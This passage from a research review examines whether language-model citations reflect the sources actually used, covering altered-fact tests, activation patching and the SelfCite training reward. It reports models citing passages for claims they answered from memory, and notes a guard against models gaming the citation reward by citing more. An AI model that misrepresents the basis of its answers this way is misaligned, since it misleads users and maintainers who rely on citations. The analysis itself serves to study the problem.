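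The three agents learned to search by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct final answers and, for R-Search, also for its search steps. None was rewarded for good citations, and none did clearly better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, and it was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan counted citations anywhere in the answer.

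The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. For the study to detect an improvement reliably, an agent would have had to halve the base model's rate on NQ and cut it by about three-quarters on QAMPARI. A 7-point improvement on RAGTruth was impossible because the base model's rate there was only 2.9%. The results therefore rule out a large improvement on NQ and HAGRID but not a modest one.

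The agents also worked in unfamiliar conditions, with five fixed passages and no search tool. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. The results might differ if the agents could search for themselves.

### Memory or word matching?

A citation that moves shows that the model chooses its sources partly by matching words, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article both times and only then looked for a passage with similar wording. Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that the model may have been following the prompt, which told it to answer only from the passages. After the planting, the cartoon summary did contain the words of its answer.

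A citation that stays the same also doesn't prove that the model used the passage, because the model could have remembered the answer and matched it to the right article.

A more direct test is to change the fact in the passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, often a year, and replaced it with a false one in every passage. The model used the passages if it then gives the false number, and answered from memory if it gives the original. When the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

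Retrieve-first models sometimes answer from memory and cite a passage anyway. On ASQA, the share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% for the one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims taken from the passages.

But models usually follow the passages, even when they can answer correctly without them. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of those it switched to the false number in the passages.

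The rates depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, moving a year by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the smaller change is the fairer test. In an earlier version, Abbas and colleagues overlooked the years in titles, so the correct year still appeared in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this cut the rate for the same model from 18.7% to 8.2%.

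The test also creates a conflict between the passage and what the model learned in training, which most ordinary questions don't have. When the original passage agrees with what the model learned, changing the passage can't show which of the two the model would have relied on without the change.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify claims the model had made from memory using small entailment models, which did no better than chance. They argue that this kind of check can't work, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. Such passages do agree in ordinary use, but in their experiment the cited passages contained a different number. A good classifier should have detected the mismatch, so the result is better evidence that small entailment models fail to detect changed dates.

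### Tracing the decision to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause of a citation inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, and ran each one twice. In one run, the prompt included a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"). In the other, it included a sentence of the same form about something else. After the answer, the model could open a citation bracket or end the sentence.

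They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal values at one point from one run into the other and measures how much its behaviour changes:

score = (L_patched − L_irrelevant) / (L_relevant − L_irrelevant)

L, the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop, is the bracket's raw score minus the full stop's. A score of 0 means the copied values made no difference, and 1 means they fully restored the preference for citing.

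Whether the model cited the document depended on many parts of the model. Early layers mark "Uganda" in the question if the same name appears in the document. Copying the values at that one word from one run to the other could turn citing on or off, although the question was identical in both. The middle layers pass this signal on, and the late layers combine it with others when the model reaches the answer. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could produce a citation by itself.

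The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though we would expect them to matter most if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may decide whether to cite in a process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues such as matching names.

This fits the planting results, but name matching was an unusually good strategy in this experiment because the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a shared name nearly always meant the document was relevant. A document that mentions Uganda without naming its capital would be a harder test. The study also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so it doesn't show how far the two processes overlap. It tested whether the model cites one document, which is a different decision from choosing among five.

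### Rewarding citations the model depends on

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, tried to train a model to cite the text it actually uses. Their model reads a long document and cites individual sentences. For a statement r, let C be the whole document and E the cited sentences. They calculate how much the statement's probability falls when they remove E, and how well it holds up when they keep only E:

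drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Adding the two cancels log p(r | C) and gives the reward:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.20 with the whole document, 0.02 without the cited sentences and 0.15 with only those sentences. The drop is 2.30, the hold is −0.29, and the reward is 2.01. If the probability without the cited sentences were 0.18, the reward would be −0.18, because the model hardly needed them. (Real probabilities are much smaller.)

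Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B. For each statement, they sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward, which raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. They then used about 2,000 questions to make preference pairs in which both answers had the same text but one had the improved citations. Training on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, gave a citation F1 of 77.9 without the extra sampling and 79.1 with it.

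The improved citations tended to be longer, so a model could learn just to cite more. To prevent this, the researchers added random nearby sentences to losing citations that were shorter. On questions that need several documents, F1 was 71.5 with this correction and 60.5 without it.

These F1 scores measure support, as judged by GPT-4o. They show that rewarding dependence on the cited text also improves support, which is useful because the reward needs no human labels or outside judge. Chuang and colleagues didn't test faithfulness separately, so the results don't show whether it improved too.

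Removing text may also be a poor test of whether the model used it. If the model remembers a fact, or another passage repeats it, removing the cited sentence hardly lowers the probability, even when the model relied on that sentence. Abbas and colleagues tried versions of the drop and hold scores on their altered passages. The average AUROC for telling remembered claims from the rest was 0.59 for drop and 0.67 for hold, where guessing scores 0.5. *ContextCite* (2024), an earlier method that estimates each sentence's influence by removing many random sets of sentences, scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on.

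Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without any passages worked better, averaging 0.79. But this mainly detects what the model learned in training, which isn't the same as what it used for the answer. A system that flagged claims this way would have been wrong more than half the time.

### Is support enough?

A reader can check a claim by opening the cited passage and seeing whether it supports the claim. This check doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the answer. As Worledge and colleagues point out, the same source would support the same sentence if a different model had written it.

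In a user study in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2025), people verified answers faster and more accurately when they could see supporting sentences. The sentences helped even though a separate model had picked them out after the answer was complete, which makes them unfaithful by the strict definition.

A faithful citation shows what the answer was based on, but that source can still be wrong. When given altered passages, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967 and cited the passages it got this from.

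If a model answers from memory and an independent source supports the answer, the source is some evidence that the answer is true. Abbas and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they object that a passage which merely agrees with a claim has no "confirmatory power". The evidence is weak if the system searched only for support, since one supporting page means little when ten others contradict the answer. A neutral search would fix that problem, but the citation still wouldn't show what the answer was based on.

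A citation can support an answer without showing why the model gave it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) studies this problem in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. A lawyer could then show that the authority doesn't apply without challenging the real basis for the verdict.

People who maintain a collection also need to know which sources the model based its answer on. If a hospital updates a dosage in its guidelines, it expects the system's answers to change. A model that answers from memory could give the old dosage and cite the new guideline. Checking the citation would catch this error, but the same check before the update would not have shown that the model was answering from memory, because its answer matched the old guideline.

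Some purposes require tracing an answer to the model's training texts rather than to retrieved passages. Worledge and colleagues give the examples of paying authors whose work shaped an answer and confirming that a model no longer uses deleted personal data. A lawyer drafting a rental contract with a model may need both kinds of source: local law that supports each clause and any out-of-state contract that the wording came from.

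Wallat and colleagues propose that a model should leave remembered statements uncited or give "model memory" as the source. Leaving them uncited would lower citation recall and give readers no passage to check. It would be more useful to keep the passage but label it as support found for the answer, not as the answer's origin. An answer-first system can apply this label to every claim it hasn't edited, but a retrieve-first system would need a better detector than any of those above to determine when the label applies.

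A model can sometimes report that the passages conflict with its memory. In about a quarter of the altered-passage tests, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false number from the passages, added the number from its memory and said that the source might be wrong. The 7-billion-parameter version did this only once.
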